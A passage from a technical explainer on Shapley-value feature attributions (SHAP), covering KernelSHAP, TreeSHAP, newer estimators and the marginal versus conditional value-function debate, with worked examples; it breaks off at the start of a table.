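- Consistency: suppose the model changes so that adding a feature raises the prediction by at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. The feature's contribution must then not fall. According to Lundberg and Lee, symmetry, dummy and additivity follow from this property.

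Their theorem is that the Shapley values are the only contributions with all three properties. They based it on a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young. Young also required symmetry, which they argued was redundant here.

Symmetry does not seem to be redundant. If the features always join in column order, and each gets the change in the prediction when it joins, the contributions sum to the right total, and a feature's contribution can fall only if its effect on some coalition falls. These contributions therefore have all three properties as stated, but for the model "x1 or x2" with both features at 1, they give x1 all the credit. Only the Shapley values remain when symmetry is a separate requirement, as in Young's theorem.

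The theorem does identify a real defect in LIME, its lack of local accuracy. With equal weights on all four copies, LIME's surrogate for the "or" model predicted 1.25 where the model predicts 1. Hiding one feature at a time is consistent but also lacks local accuracy, since it gives both features a contribution of 0.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit as SHAP does. They asked 30 online participants to divide a sickness score of 2 between fever and cough, when the score is 5 with either symptom alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. The Shapley value gives each symptom 1, the average of adding 5 when it comes first and subtracting 3 when it comes second. Another 52 participants divided $5 among three men whose pay depended on the best score any of them achieved. The men had scored 5, 4 and 0, so their Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The most common answers agreed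 much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, the other methods tested. This suggests that the division seems natural in small problems that people fully understand, but it does not show that the division helps them with an unfamiliar model.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP is the estimator that Lundberg and Lee built on the link with LIME. It has five steps:

1. The analyst samples coalitions, each written as a row of 1s and 0s.
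2. The analyst turns each coalition into a model input, filling in the absent features from the reference data, and asks the model for a prediction.
3. The analyst computes a weight for each coalition.
4. The analyst fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the model's output from the 1s and 0s.
5. The regression's coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

The weight of a coalition with k of the M features present is

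π(k) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features has a weight of 1/10, and a coalition of five has a weight of only 1/700.

Molnar explains why the smallest and largest coalitions get the most weight. A coalition of one feature shows what that feature does alone, and a coalition of all but one shows what the missing feature adds to the others, including interactions. A coalition of half the features reveals little about any one of them, and there are many such coalitions. LIME instead gives a coalition less weight the more features are missing, so nearly empty coalitions get the least.

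The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite. The regression must therefore match the model exactly at these two points, which gives local accuracy. In practice, the software imposes these two conditions directly.

The analyst can also save effort by choosing coalitions carefully. Molnar suggests starting with all 2M coalitions that have one feature present or one absent, then adding those with two present or two absent if the budget allows, and sampling only from the remaining sizes.

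The "or" model is small enough that we can evaluate every coalition. The instance is x1 = 1, x2 = 1, and the reference data are the single point x1 = 0, x2 = 0.

| Features present | Model input | Prediction | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0 | 0 | infinite |
| x1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| x2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| x1 and x2 | 1, 1 | 1 | infinite |

The top row forces φ₀ to be 0, and the bottom row forces φ₁ + φ₂ to be 1. The regression can then only minimise the errors in the two middle rows:

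½(1 − φ₁)² + ½(1 − φ₂)²

Substituting φ₂ = 1 − φ₁ gives ½(1 − φ₁)² + ½φ₁², which is smallest at φ₁ = 1/2, so each feature gets 1/2. The linear model fits the middle rows poorly, predicting 1/2 where the black box predicts 1, but its coefficients are still the exact Shapley values.

Contributions measured against a set of reference points are the average of the contributions measured against each point separately. This makes the two answers compatible. Each feature contributes 1/2 compared with the point (0, 0). Each contributes 0 compared with any of the other three points, because the prediction is 1 before either feature is added and stays there. When all four combinations are equally common in the reference data, each feature's contribution is therefore the average of 1/2, 0, 0 and 0, which is the 1/8 found earlier for the same instance.

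Lundberg and Lee tested KernelSHAP on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used three out of a hundred. For the same number of model calls, it was more accurate than the 2014 sampler, because each prediction helps estimate all the contributions. They also mention that, while writing the paper, they found an equivalent regression formula for Shapley values that Charnes and colleagues had published in econometrics in 1988.

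### Forward and backward passes

KernelSHAP is no longer the shap package's default, because it is slower than the alternatives. For models of unknown structure, Molnar recommends the permutation method, which goes through the features in a random order and then in reverse.

Suppose the order for Molnar's apartment is cat ban, floor area, park, floor level. The analyst starts from a reference apartment and replaces its values one by one with those of the apartment to be explained, recording the model's prediction after each replacement. Each change in the prediction is one estimate of the contribution of the feature just replaced. The analyst then starts again from the reference apartment and replaces the values in reverse order. Each feature's contribution is the average of its changes over both passes for several random orders.

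This saves model calls because each prediction ends one step and starts the next. With four features and one reference apartment, the forward pass takes five predictions. The backward pass needs only three more, since it shares its two endpoints with the forward pass. Eight predictions therefore give two estimates per feature, compared with one from the 2014 sampler. The estimates also have the right sum after a single pass, because the intermediate predictions cancel.

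The backward pass also splits each pairwise interaction equally, since the feature that joins later in one pass joins earlier in the other. If a model has no interactions among three or more features, one forward and one backward pass give the exact Shapley values for that reference point. In the "or" model, for example, with the reference point (0, 0), x1 gets 1 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second, for an average of 1/2.

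### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP, by Lundberg, Erion and Lee, computes Shapley values for decision trees and their ensembles without sampling coalitions. According to Molnar, it reduces the running time from the order of TL2^M to the order of TLD², where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves in any tree, M is the number of features and D is the depth of the deepest tree. With 100 trees of depth 5, 32 leaves per tree and 20 features, the first expression is about 3.4 billion and the second is 80,000.

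TreeSHAP can compute Shapley values faster because a tree has few distinct predictions. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves, so adding a feature to a coalition often doesn't change the prediction. TreeSHAP follows the paths through the tree and considers only the coalitions that change the prediction.

For example, a tree for "x1 or x2" first checks x1 and predicts 1 if x1 is 1. Otherwise it checks x2 and predicts 1 if x2 is 1 and 0 if x2 is 0. The instance is again (1, 1) and the reference point is (0, 0).

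| Leaf | Who must be present | Prediction | x1's share | x2's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | x1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 1 | x2 but not x1 | 1 | −1/2 | +1/2 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0 | neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In half of the orders, x2 joins first and moves the input to the middle leaf, and then x1 joins and moves it away. For that leaf, x2 therefore gets a share of +1/2 and x1 a share of −1/2. Adding up the columns gives 1/2 for each feature, as before, without listing all the coalitions. This saves no work with two features, but it does with a hundred, because a path of five splits involves at most five of them.

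TreeSHAP has two versions. The interventional version computes the Shapley values described so far, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of reference rows. The path-dependent version treats absent features differently. TreeSHAP is not model-agnostic because it uses the tree's splits.

Molnar believes that this speed was key to SHAP's popularity, because it lets people compute contributions for every row of a data set and then summarise them. SHAP feature importance, for example, is the average absolute contribution of a feature. In Molnar's penguin model, it is 25 percentage points for body mass. In the "or" model with uniform data, x1's contributions are 1/8, 3/8, −1/8 and −3/8 in the four cases, so its importance is 1/4. SHAP importance measures how far a feature moves the predictions, whereas permutation feature importance measures how much the model's accuracy depends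 on the feature. If a model overfits to a feature, that feature can have high SHAP importance without improving predictions for new cases.

### Lower error from the same number of predictions

For other kinds of model, evaluating coalitions still takes most of the computation. If the analyst averages over a hundred reference rows, each coalition takes a hundred model calls. Researchers have therefore looked for estimators that get closer to the exact values with the same number of coalitions.

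One approach changes which coalitions the analyst draws. KernelSHAP draws them in proportion to their weights, so with ten features about 20% of its draws contain a single feature and only 7% contain five. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, instead use leverage scores, a standard measure of how important each data point is to a regression. They prove that a coalition's leverage score depends only on its size and that every size has the same total score. The analyst can therefore pick a size at random and then a random coalition of that size, so each of the nine sizes comes up 11% of the time. The regression corrects for the different sampling rates, so it still estimates the Shapley values.

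On eight data sets, this method, Leverage SHAP, had on average about half the error of the shap package's KernelSHAP, and it consistently did better than the permutation method. It also pairs every coalition with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. Pairing alone cut the error by a factor of roughly four or more.

A linear model, however, is often a poor imitation of the black box. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, replace it with boosted trees:

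1. The analyst evaluates a sample of coalitions and trains boosted trees to predict the results.
2. The analyst computes the exact Shapley values of these trees, which is fast.
3. The analyst uses sampling to estimate the Shapley values of whatever the trees got wrong, and adds them to the values from step 2.

Because Shapley values are additive, the two parts sum to the right answer. The better the trees fit, the smaller the part that depends on sampling. Trees overfit their training data, so Witter and colleagues split the coalitions into ten groups and correct each set of trees on the group it was not trained on.

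They compared the estimators with 40 coalitions per feature. The table gives each estimator's average squared error over eight data sets, relative to the squared size of the exact contributions. The square root of this relative error is roughly the size of the error as a share of the contributions.

| Estimator | Relative squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation method | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
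| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Regression-adjusted trees | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

The best estimator's squared error is 11 times lower than the permutation method's and 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's. But even the worst estimator is off by only about 4%, which would rarely change how someone reads a single explanation. The gains matter more when each prediction takes a lot of compute or when the reader is interested in small contributions.

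With few coalitions, the tree version did worse than KernelSHAP. The test may also have favoured the tree version. For data sets with 30 or more features, exact Shapley values were available only for tree models, so Witter and colleagues explained random forests. Boosted trees should imitate random forests well.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing coalitions with their complements helps so much. They split the value function v into two parts:

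odd part of v(Q) = [v(Q) − v(complement of Q)] / 2

even part of v(Q) = [v(Q) + v(complement of Q)] / 2

The Shapley values of the even part are always zero, so only the odd part matters. Evaluating a coalition together with its complement gives the odd part exactly. In the "or" example with reference point (0, 0), the predictions are 0 for the empty coalition and 1 for the other three.

| Features present | v | Odd part | Even part |
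|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The odd part goes up by 1/2 with each feature that joins, so it is linear, although the "or" model is not. The odd part is also linear for any other model that has only pairwise interactions. This fits Mayer and Wüthrich's 2025 proof that KernelSHAP with pairing recovers the exact Shapley values for such models.

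Fumagalli and colleagues' estimator, OddSHAP, models only the odd part. It evaluates coalitions in pairs, fits boosted trees to find the most important groups with an odd number of features, and then runs a regression on those groups and the single features. In tests against ten other estimators on eight models, with about 100 coalitions per feature, its average rank was 1.5, compared with 2.6 for regression-adjusted trees, 3.3 for Leverage SHAP and 5.6 for permutation sampling. On crime data with 101 features, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.75 for Leverage SHAP and 2.7 for permutation sampling. The advantage requires a reasonably large number of coalitions. With fewer than ten per feature, OddSHAP returns the Shapley values of the boosted trees.

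All of these estimators use a rule for drawing coalitions that is fixed before any results come in. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each new pair of coalitions by how much it should reduce the remaining uncertainty about the contributions. It models the odd part with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty for every coalition not yet evaluated. Across 14 explanation tasks, it had lower overall error than KernelSHAP, the permutation method, OddSHAP and the other methods tested at every budget from 256 to 8,192 coalitions. It matched OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as half the evaluations.

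Choosing the coalitions also takes time. OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner if one evaluation takes a hundredth of a second, but the adaptive method is more accurate for the same total time if one takes a tenth of a second or more. An earlier adaptive method took 18 hours to choose 2,048 coalitions for the crime data, and the new one takes less than a minute. Other estimators still did better than the new method on a few tasks with at most 20 features.

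### Provable bounds for neural networks

A sampling estimate can be wrong by an unknown amount. Computing the exact value for a general neural network is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes a lower and an upper bound for each contribution and narrows the gap between them step by step.

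Their method, VeriSHAP, uses techniques from neural network verification, which can bound a network's output over a whole range of inputs at once. It starts with all the coalitions in one group and bounds the effect of adding a feature to any of them. It then splits the group into coalitions with and without some other feature, and bounds the effect in each half. In the "or" example with reference point (0, 0), adding x1 changes the prediction by between 0 and 1, so its contribution is also in that range. After a split on x2, the effect is exactly 1 when x2 is absent and 0 when it is present. Each half has a weight of 1/2, so the contribution is 1/2.

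For a model with many features, VeriSHAP can stop splitting wherever the network behaves linearly. For example, Boetius and colleagues divided an image of a handwritten digit into 64 patches, which form 2⁶⁴ coalitions. VeriSHAP found the exact contributions in 34 seconds because the network's output was the same for many coalitions.

Results on tabular data were more mixed. Listing every coalition was faster for tables with up to 20 features, but ran out of memory beyond that. VeriSHAP computed exact values for up to 25 features, which took about five minutes. For a data set with 60 features, it brought every contribution within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds, but could not reach 1% within the limits of the test. A 10% margin is wide if a feature's contribution is only a few percent. On three other data sets with fewer than 60 features, the method found no tight bounds.

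The exact values also allowed a fairer test of the estimators on neural networks. Leverage SHAP again did better than KernelSHAP, but the results of the regression-adjusted trees varied widely across data sets. This supports the suspicion that the regression-adjusted trees did well earlier partly because the models being explained were tree models.

### How many coalitions are enough

According to Molnar, the shap package uses ten permutations by default. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) replaces a fixed number with a stopping rule. The analyst keeps sampling until the largest standard error is below a chosen small fraction of the gap between the highest and lowest contributions. If the contributions range from −0.2 to 0.3 and the chosen fraction is 1%, sampling stops when every standard error is below 0.005. The rule works badly when all the contributions are nearly equal, because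 the gap is then close to zero.

Musco and Witter prove that Leverage SHAP needs on the order of n log n + n/ε coalitions for n features, where ε sets the allowed error. Going from 10 features to 100 multiplies n log n by 20, while the number of possible coalitions rises from about a thousand to about 10³⁰. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) gave the first comparable guarantees for KernelSHAP itself in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*. *Adalina* (2026) reports a bound on the order of (n/ε²) × log(1/δ) evaluations for a modified version of KernelSHAP, where δ is the probability of exceeding that error. Under this bound, halving the allowed error takes four times as many evaluations.

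These results describe growth rates, so an analyst cannot use them to choose between 500 and 5,000 coalitions. Leverage SHAP's error also depends on how well a linear function can approximate the value function, which the analyst does not know in advance. A model with strong interactions needs more coalitions than a nearly additive one with the same number of features. Musco and Witter add that it is computationally hard in general to guarantee an error that is small relative to the contributions.

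Exact calculation is feasible for linear and additive models, for tree ensembles, and for any model with up to about 20 features if it makes predictions quickly. In Boetius and colleagues' tests, evaluating all of the roughly one million coalitions of 20 features took about nine seconds on a graphics processor. A model that needs a tenth of a second per coalition would take 29 hours, so estimating the values is more practical.

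## Correlated features and what it means for a feature to be absent

Better estimators approximate the Shapley values of a given value function more accurately, but they don't determine which value function to use. A model that expects ten inputs cannot run on three, so every method has to replace the absent features with something. When features are correlated, the choice of replacement can change the contributions a great deal.

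Let Q be the coalition of known features, x_Q their values in the instance, and X_R the values of the remaining features, which vary at random. The marginal value function is

v(Q) = E[f(x_Q, X_R)]

and the conditional value function is

v(Q) = E[f(x_Q, X_R), given that X_Q = x_Q]

With the marginal function, the analyst draws the absent values from the reference data without regard to the known ones, while with the conditional function, the drawn values are likely to occur together with the known ones. Suppose an apartment's floor area is known to be 200 square metres and its number of rooms is absent. The marginal calculation uses the room counts of all apartments, including one-room apartments, while the conditional calculation uses those of apartments of about that size. If the features are independent, the two functions are equal.

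### A feature and its exact copy

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a small example. The model is f = x1, so it ignores a second feature, x2, which always equals x1. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The two value functions for the instance (1, 1) are as follows.

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
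| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

The marginal and conditional values differ only when x2 is the only known feature. In the data, x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, so the conditional value is 1. The marginal calculation draws x1 from all the data, which gives 1/2. Averaged over both orders of adding the features, the marginal contributions are 1/2 for x1 and 0 for x2, and the conditional contributions are 1/4 each.

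Both pairs add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. The marginal answer correctly describes the function the model computes, since changing x2 never changes the output. Knowing either x1 or x2 alone is enough to predict the output perfectly, and the conditional answer correctly reflects this information in the features.

Conditional contributions are therefore the same for models that agree on all real cases. With these data, f = x1, f = x2 and f = (x1 or x2) all make the same predictions.

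| Model | Marginal contributions at (1, 1) | Conditional contributions at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1/2 and 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| x2 | 0 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| x1 or x2 | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/4 and 1/4 |

Marginal contributions distinguish the three models, but only by using predictions for mixed instances that never occur, such as x1 = 1 with x2 = 0. Those predictions can be very strange. Suppose the model is f = x1, except that it returns 11 when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Nobody who used it on real cases would notice, but the marginal contributions at (1, 1) become +3 and −2.5, while the conditional ones stay at 1/4 each. Few real models are this extreme, but no training data constrains a flexible model's predictions for such inputs. A model's builder can also deliberately make marginal explanations misleading.

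One remedy in Molnar's *Shapley Values* is to replace correlated features together and give them one joint contribution. In the copied-feature example, the pair gets 1/2 with either value function, and the method creates no impossible instances. But the explanation no longer shows which of the two features the model uses.

### Conditional definitions and marginal calculations

In their 2014 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko defined the expected prediction for a subset of features as a conditional expectation. They assumed that features are independent, which makes the conditional and marginal value functions equal and lets the sampling algorithm combine values from the instance being explained with values from a randomly drawn instance. On correlated data, the algorithm computes the marginal version. In the copied-feature example, it gives 1/2 and 0, whereas their conditional definition gives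 1/4 and 1/4.

Lundberg and Lee also defined SHAP by conditional expectations, and used marginal expectations to approximate them in KernelSHAP. The later dispute is largely about whether the definition or the approximation was the mistake.

In the marginal calculation, an analyst can either take all the absent values from one row of the data, which keeps the correlations among them, or draw each value separately. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, illustrate the difference with the model x1·x2, where the two features are again always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average prediction is 1/2 with whole rows but 1/4 with separate draws, because separately drawn features are both 1 only a quarter of the time. At (1, 1), each feature's contribution is 1/4 with whole rows and 3/8 with separate draws. The contributions from separate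 draws are therefore relative to 1/4 instead of the model's actual average prediction of 1/2.

### The case for conditional estimates

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, regard the conditional version as correct and the marginal one as a poor approximation to it. They think v(Q) should resemble the prediction someone would expect if they knew only the values in Q. The conditional expectation is the guess at the model's output with the smallest average squared error, given those values.

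Analysts rarely know the conditional distribution, so they have to estimate it. One option is to assume that the features are jointly normal, which gives a formula for the conditional distribution. For two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the expected value of x1 given x2 is ρ·x2. For the model f = x1 at (1, 1), the contributions are then 1 − ρ/2 for x1 and ρ/2 for x2. With a correlation of 0.9, x1 gets 0.55 and x2 gets 0.45, even though the model doesn't use x2. The marginal contributions are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2 whatever the correlation.

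Another of their estimators uses the training data directly:

1. The analyst measures how far each training row is from the instance, using only the known features.
2. Each row gets the weight exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is that distance and σ is a setting that the analyst chooses.
3. The analyst writes the instance's known values into each row, asks the model for a prediction and takes the weighted average.

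With σ = 0.1, a row at distance 0.1 has a weight of 0.61 and a row at distance 0.3 has a weight of 0.01. As σ grows, the weights become equal and the result approaches the marginal one. Few rows resemble the instance in many features at once, so Aas and colleagues also combined the approaches, using weighted rows for coalitions of up to three features and the normal distribution for larger ones.

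They tested the estimators on simulated data, for which they could calculate the conditional Shapley values accurately. In a linear model with three normally distributed features, KernelSHAP did well when the features were independent, but every conditional estimator beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. They also ran a harder test with ten skewed features and a boosted-tree model. The table gives the mean absolute error of the contributions over 1,000 test instances.

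| Estimator | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Normal distribution with transformed features (Gaussian copula) | 0.526 |
| Normal distribution | 0.377 |
| Weighted rows | 0.307 |
| Weighted rows and normal distribution combined | 0.199 |

The "true" contributions in this test are conditional by definition, so KernelSHAP's error mostly measures how far apart the two definitions are. The table cannot show which definition is better. Among the conditional estimators, errors vary by a factor of more than two.

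Aas and colleagues also explained a model, trained on 12,696 cases, that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank transactions. KernelSHAP and the combined estimator largely agreed on two features that were nearly independent of all the others. They gave very different contributions for two strongly correlated features, one of which was the highest balance on the checking account. Aas and colleagues also sorted the features into twelve correlated groups and added up the contributions in each. For one customer, the last group raised the predicted probability of default more than any other group according to the combined estimator, but lowered it more than any other group according to KernelSHAP. Aas and colleagues trust the combined estimator's result more because of their simulations, but both results may be correct answers to different questions.

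### The case for marginal estimates

Sundararajan and Najmi object that conditional contributions can credit features that the model does not use. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, yet the other seven also had non-zero conditional contributions. An auditor checking whether a model ignores some feature could wrongly conclude from such numbers that the model uses it.

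However, if x2 in the copied-feature example is a person's sex and x1 is a perfect proxy for it, the marginal contribution of sex is 0 even though the predictions follow sex exactly. The zero correctly shows that the model does not use that column, but it does not show that men and women get the same predictions.

A feature's conditional contribution can also fall when increasing that feature raises the prediction. In another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model is 100·x + y and three combinations of x and y are equally common: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Going from (1, 0) to (1, 1) raises the prediction from 100 to 101, but y's contribution falls from about +16.1 to −7.9. In these data, y = 0 always comes with x = 1, so learning that y is 0 raises the expected prediction. The contribution of y comes mostly from this information about x.

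Sparse data are also a problem if the analyst estimates the conditional expectation by averaging over rows that match the instance exactly. A numerical feature's value may appear only in the instance's own row. Whichever feature is added first then brings the estimate to the model's prediction for that instance, so all features get equal contributions, however the model uses them. Sundararajan and Najmi could produce this result on the diabetes data by adding a tiny amount of noise. Counting nearby values as matches removes the problem, but the contributions then depend on how close a value must be to count. The σ of Aas and colleagues is a similar setting.

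Janzing and colleagues reach the marginal version through the theory of causation. Someone who observes a low barometer reading expects rain, but someone who turns the needle by hand does not. Causal theory writes the second case as E[Y | do(X = x)], the expected value of Y after someone sets X to x. Janzing and colleagues apply this to a model's input columns, which they distinguish from the features of the person or object described. Setting one column leaves the other columns as they were, so

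E[Y | do(X_Q = x_Q)] = E[f(x_Q, X_R)]

where Y is the model's output. The right-hand side is the marginal value function, which is why many researchers call it interventional. The argument needs no knowledge of what causes what in the world, because the inputs certainly cause the output.

Their experiments used linear models, for which they took βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]) as the correct contribution. In one experiment, they picked four features at random from a data set of smartphone sensor readings, predicted one from the other three and explained the result, repeating this 1,000 times. The marginal estimates were closer to the correct values than the conditional ones. But that formula is the marginal contribution, so the test favors marginal estimates, just as the test by Aas and colleagues favors conditional ones.

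*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), by Chen and co-authors, argues that neither value function is right in general and that the choice depends on whether the user wants contributions that are "true to the model" or "true to the data". The marginal version better suits an engineer who wants to know which columns affect the output, while the conditional version better suits a researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about the predictions. The labels are easy to confuse. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains them correctly but then describes the conditional values as crediting only features relevant to the model's behaviour, which the copied-feature example contradicts.

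### Which property the conditional version breaks

Molnar's guide gives two different answers. *Shapley Values* says that conditional sampling violates symmetry, and *SHAP* says that it violates the dummy property.

Strictly, it violates neither. Shapley's theorem is about a value function, and the conditional contributions are the Shapley values of the conditional value function. In the copied-feature example, adding x2 to the empty coalition raises that function from 1/2 to 1, so x2 is not a dummy in the game and gets a share. The violations appear only when the properties refer to the model instead:

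- Dummy: a feature that never affects the model's output should get 0. The marginal version satisfies this, and the conditional version does not.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the model's output and they have the same value in the instance, they should get equal contributions. Both versions can break this.

In Sundararajan and Najmi's example of broken symmetry, the features are independent, so the two versions give the same contributions. The model is x + y, and each feature is 1 or 2. If x is 2 with probability p and y is 2 with probability q, their contributions at (2, 2) are 1 − p and 1 − q. Janzing and colleagues see nothing wrong with these contributions being unequal, because the rarer value is further from its average and accounts for more of the difference from the average prediction. Since this example doesn't distinguish the two versions, the chapter *SHAP*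 names the property that does.

Sundararajan and Najmi also say that the conditional version breaks additivity. Their example adds the models y² and x. They give y a contribution of 22.5 in the first model, 0 in the second and 13.25 in the sum. The mismatch arises because they count only one feature as a player in each separate model but both in the sum. If both features are players in every model, y gets 11.25 in the first and 2 in the second, which add up to 13.25.

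"The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" favors taking every absent value from a single reference point, a method it calls Baseline Shapley. The paper proves that only this method satisfies a set of properties defined on the model, including dummy, additivity and independence from units, so switching a feature from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the contributions. Averaging Baseline Shapley over many reference points, each a whole row of data, gives the marginal version.

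### Versions that use causal knowledge

The causal argument of Janzing and colleagues covers only how the model's inputs affect its output. Other researchers want contributions to reflect how features affect one another, for example how education affects occupation. This requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects.

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several such methods. Causal Shapley values use E[f(X) | do(X_Q = x_Q)], where setting a feature also changes whatever it causes in the world. Asymmetric Shapley values instead use only the orders in which causes join before their effects. The copied-feature example shows how much the attributions depend on the assumed graph.

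| Method | Assumed cause | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | none needed | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | none needed | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Causal | x1 causes x2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Causal | x2 causes x1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Asymmetric | x1 causes x2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Asymmetric | x2 causes x1 | 0 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the feature the model ignores gets all the credit. That makes sense if the question is what ultimately led to the prediction, but it would mislead someone checking the model's code.

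Sun and colleagues object that asymmetric values never credit a cause with the contribution it makes jointly with its effects, because the effects are always added after the cause. Their method, DAG-SHAP, assigns contributions to the arrows of the graph. A feature's contribution is the total for the arrows that leave it. In their example, X1 lies between 0 and 1, X2 equals X1 plus an independent amount between 0 and 1, and the model returns the larger of the two. They explain the instance (1, 2) relative to (0, 0).

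| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Causal | 3/4 | 5/4 |
| DAG-SHAP | 3/2 | 1/2 |

When X1 is 1, X2 and the output both have an expected value of 1.5. DAG-SHAP credits that 1.5 to x1 and the remaining 0.5 to x2. The marginal contributions are the reverse, because the model computes its output directly from x2.

Sun and colleagues also tested the methods with neural networks on artificial data and on US census data. The table gives each method's mean absolute error.

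| Method | Artificial data | Census data |
|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 |
| Causal | 58.75 | 0.21 |
| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 0.63 |

The DAG-SHAP paper uses its own benchmark, built by splitting causes into separate copies for each arrow in the causal graph so that an existing method would have the desired properties. The results show that DAG-SHAP achieves its aim, but they give no independent evidence that the aim is right. The graph for the census data was also assumed.

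A conditional contribution can mislead even when every feature in it carries real information. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. The reading is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 (if diabetic) + noise

Carbohydrates average 60, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Carbohydrate intake is independent of diabetes, yet Shapley values based on conditional expectations count a large breakfast as evidence against the disease. A reading of 129 after 60 units of carbohydrates is exactly halfway between the expected readings with and without diabetes, so the probability of diabetes stays at 15%. If the patient ate 110 units, breakfast fully explains the same reading, and the probability falls below 0.01%.

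This is correct as diagnosis, but a reader could take it to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe therefore treat the other features as if someone had set them, while still observing the feature of interest. Setting the glucose value cuts its link with breakfast, so the contribution of carbohydrates becomes zero. Their method explains the disease rather than a model's prediction, so it does not replace the other versions. Switching to marginal contributions would not help, because a good model would use carbohydrates to correct the glucose reading. Martin and Haufe note that the coefficients of linear models have the same problem.

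### The two versions of TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP has a setting for the same choice. The interventional version fills in absent features with values from reference rows, so it computes marginal contributions. The path-dependent version needs no reference rows. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training instances that went each way.

Those counts partly reflect correlations, so *SHAP* describes the path-dependent values as similar to conditional ones. The resemblance can be weak, because the counts depend on how the tree arranges its splits. Suppose x1 and x2 are fair and agree 90% of the time, and the model is again f = x1. One tree splits only on x1. Another makes identical predictions but splits on x2 first and then on x1 in both branches. The results at (1, 1) are as follows.

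| Tree | Path-dependent | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| splits on x1 only | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| splits on x2, then x1 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0 |

The conditional contributions are 0.3 and 0.2 for both trees, so the path-dependent version gives them only for the second tree. This fits the experiments of Aas and colleagues, in which TreeSHAP's values were hardly closer to the conditional values than KernelSHAP's and were sometimes further away.

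The shap package used to compute path-dependent values and now computes interventional ones by default, so two analyses of the same model can give different results because they used different versions.

### Choosing the reference data

Analysts who use the marginal version can avoid many unrealistic mixtures by choosing the reference data more carefully. When Molnar explains the prediction for his male Adelie penguin with all penguins as reference data, the mixed instances combine the body of one species with the bill of another. When he uses only Adelies, the mixtures are more plausible. Body weight also matters more in that comparison, because some other penguins are much heavier, so a weight that is ordinary among all penguins can be high for an Adelie.

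This resembles conditioning on species, but the contributions now add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for Adelies. If species is a feature of the model, its contribution is 0. If the group is narrow enough, every contribution is 0. In the copied-feature example, using only rows with x2 = 1 raises the average prediction to 1, and both contributions become 0.

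Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using this effect deliberately. For a refused loan applicant, the analyst can choose a reference point that matches the applicant on every feature they cannot change, such as age. The explanation then attributes the decision only to features the applicant can change. But age would get a contribution of 0 even if the model relied on it heavily, so the explanation would be useless for detecting age discrimination.

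## What a contribution does not say about changing a feature

A positive contribution isn't necessarily a reason to raise the feature, and a feature with a contribution of zero can still matter. Two small models show this. Each has one feature, x, which is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the instance being explained has x = 1. With only one feature, the contribution is the prediction minus the average prediction.

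| Model | Prediction at 0 | at 1 | at 2 | Average | Contribution at x = 1 |
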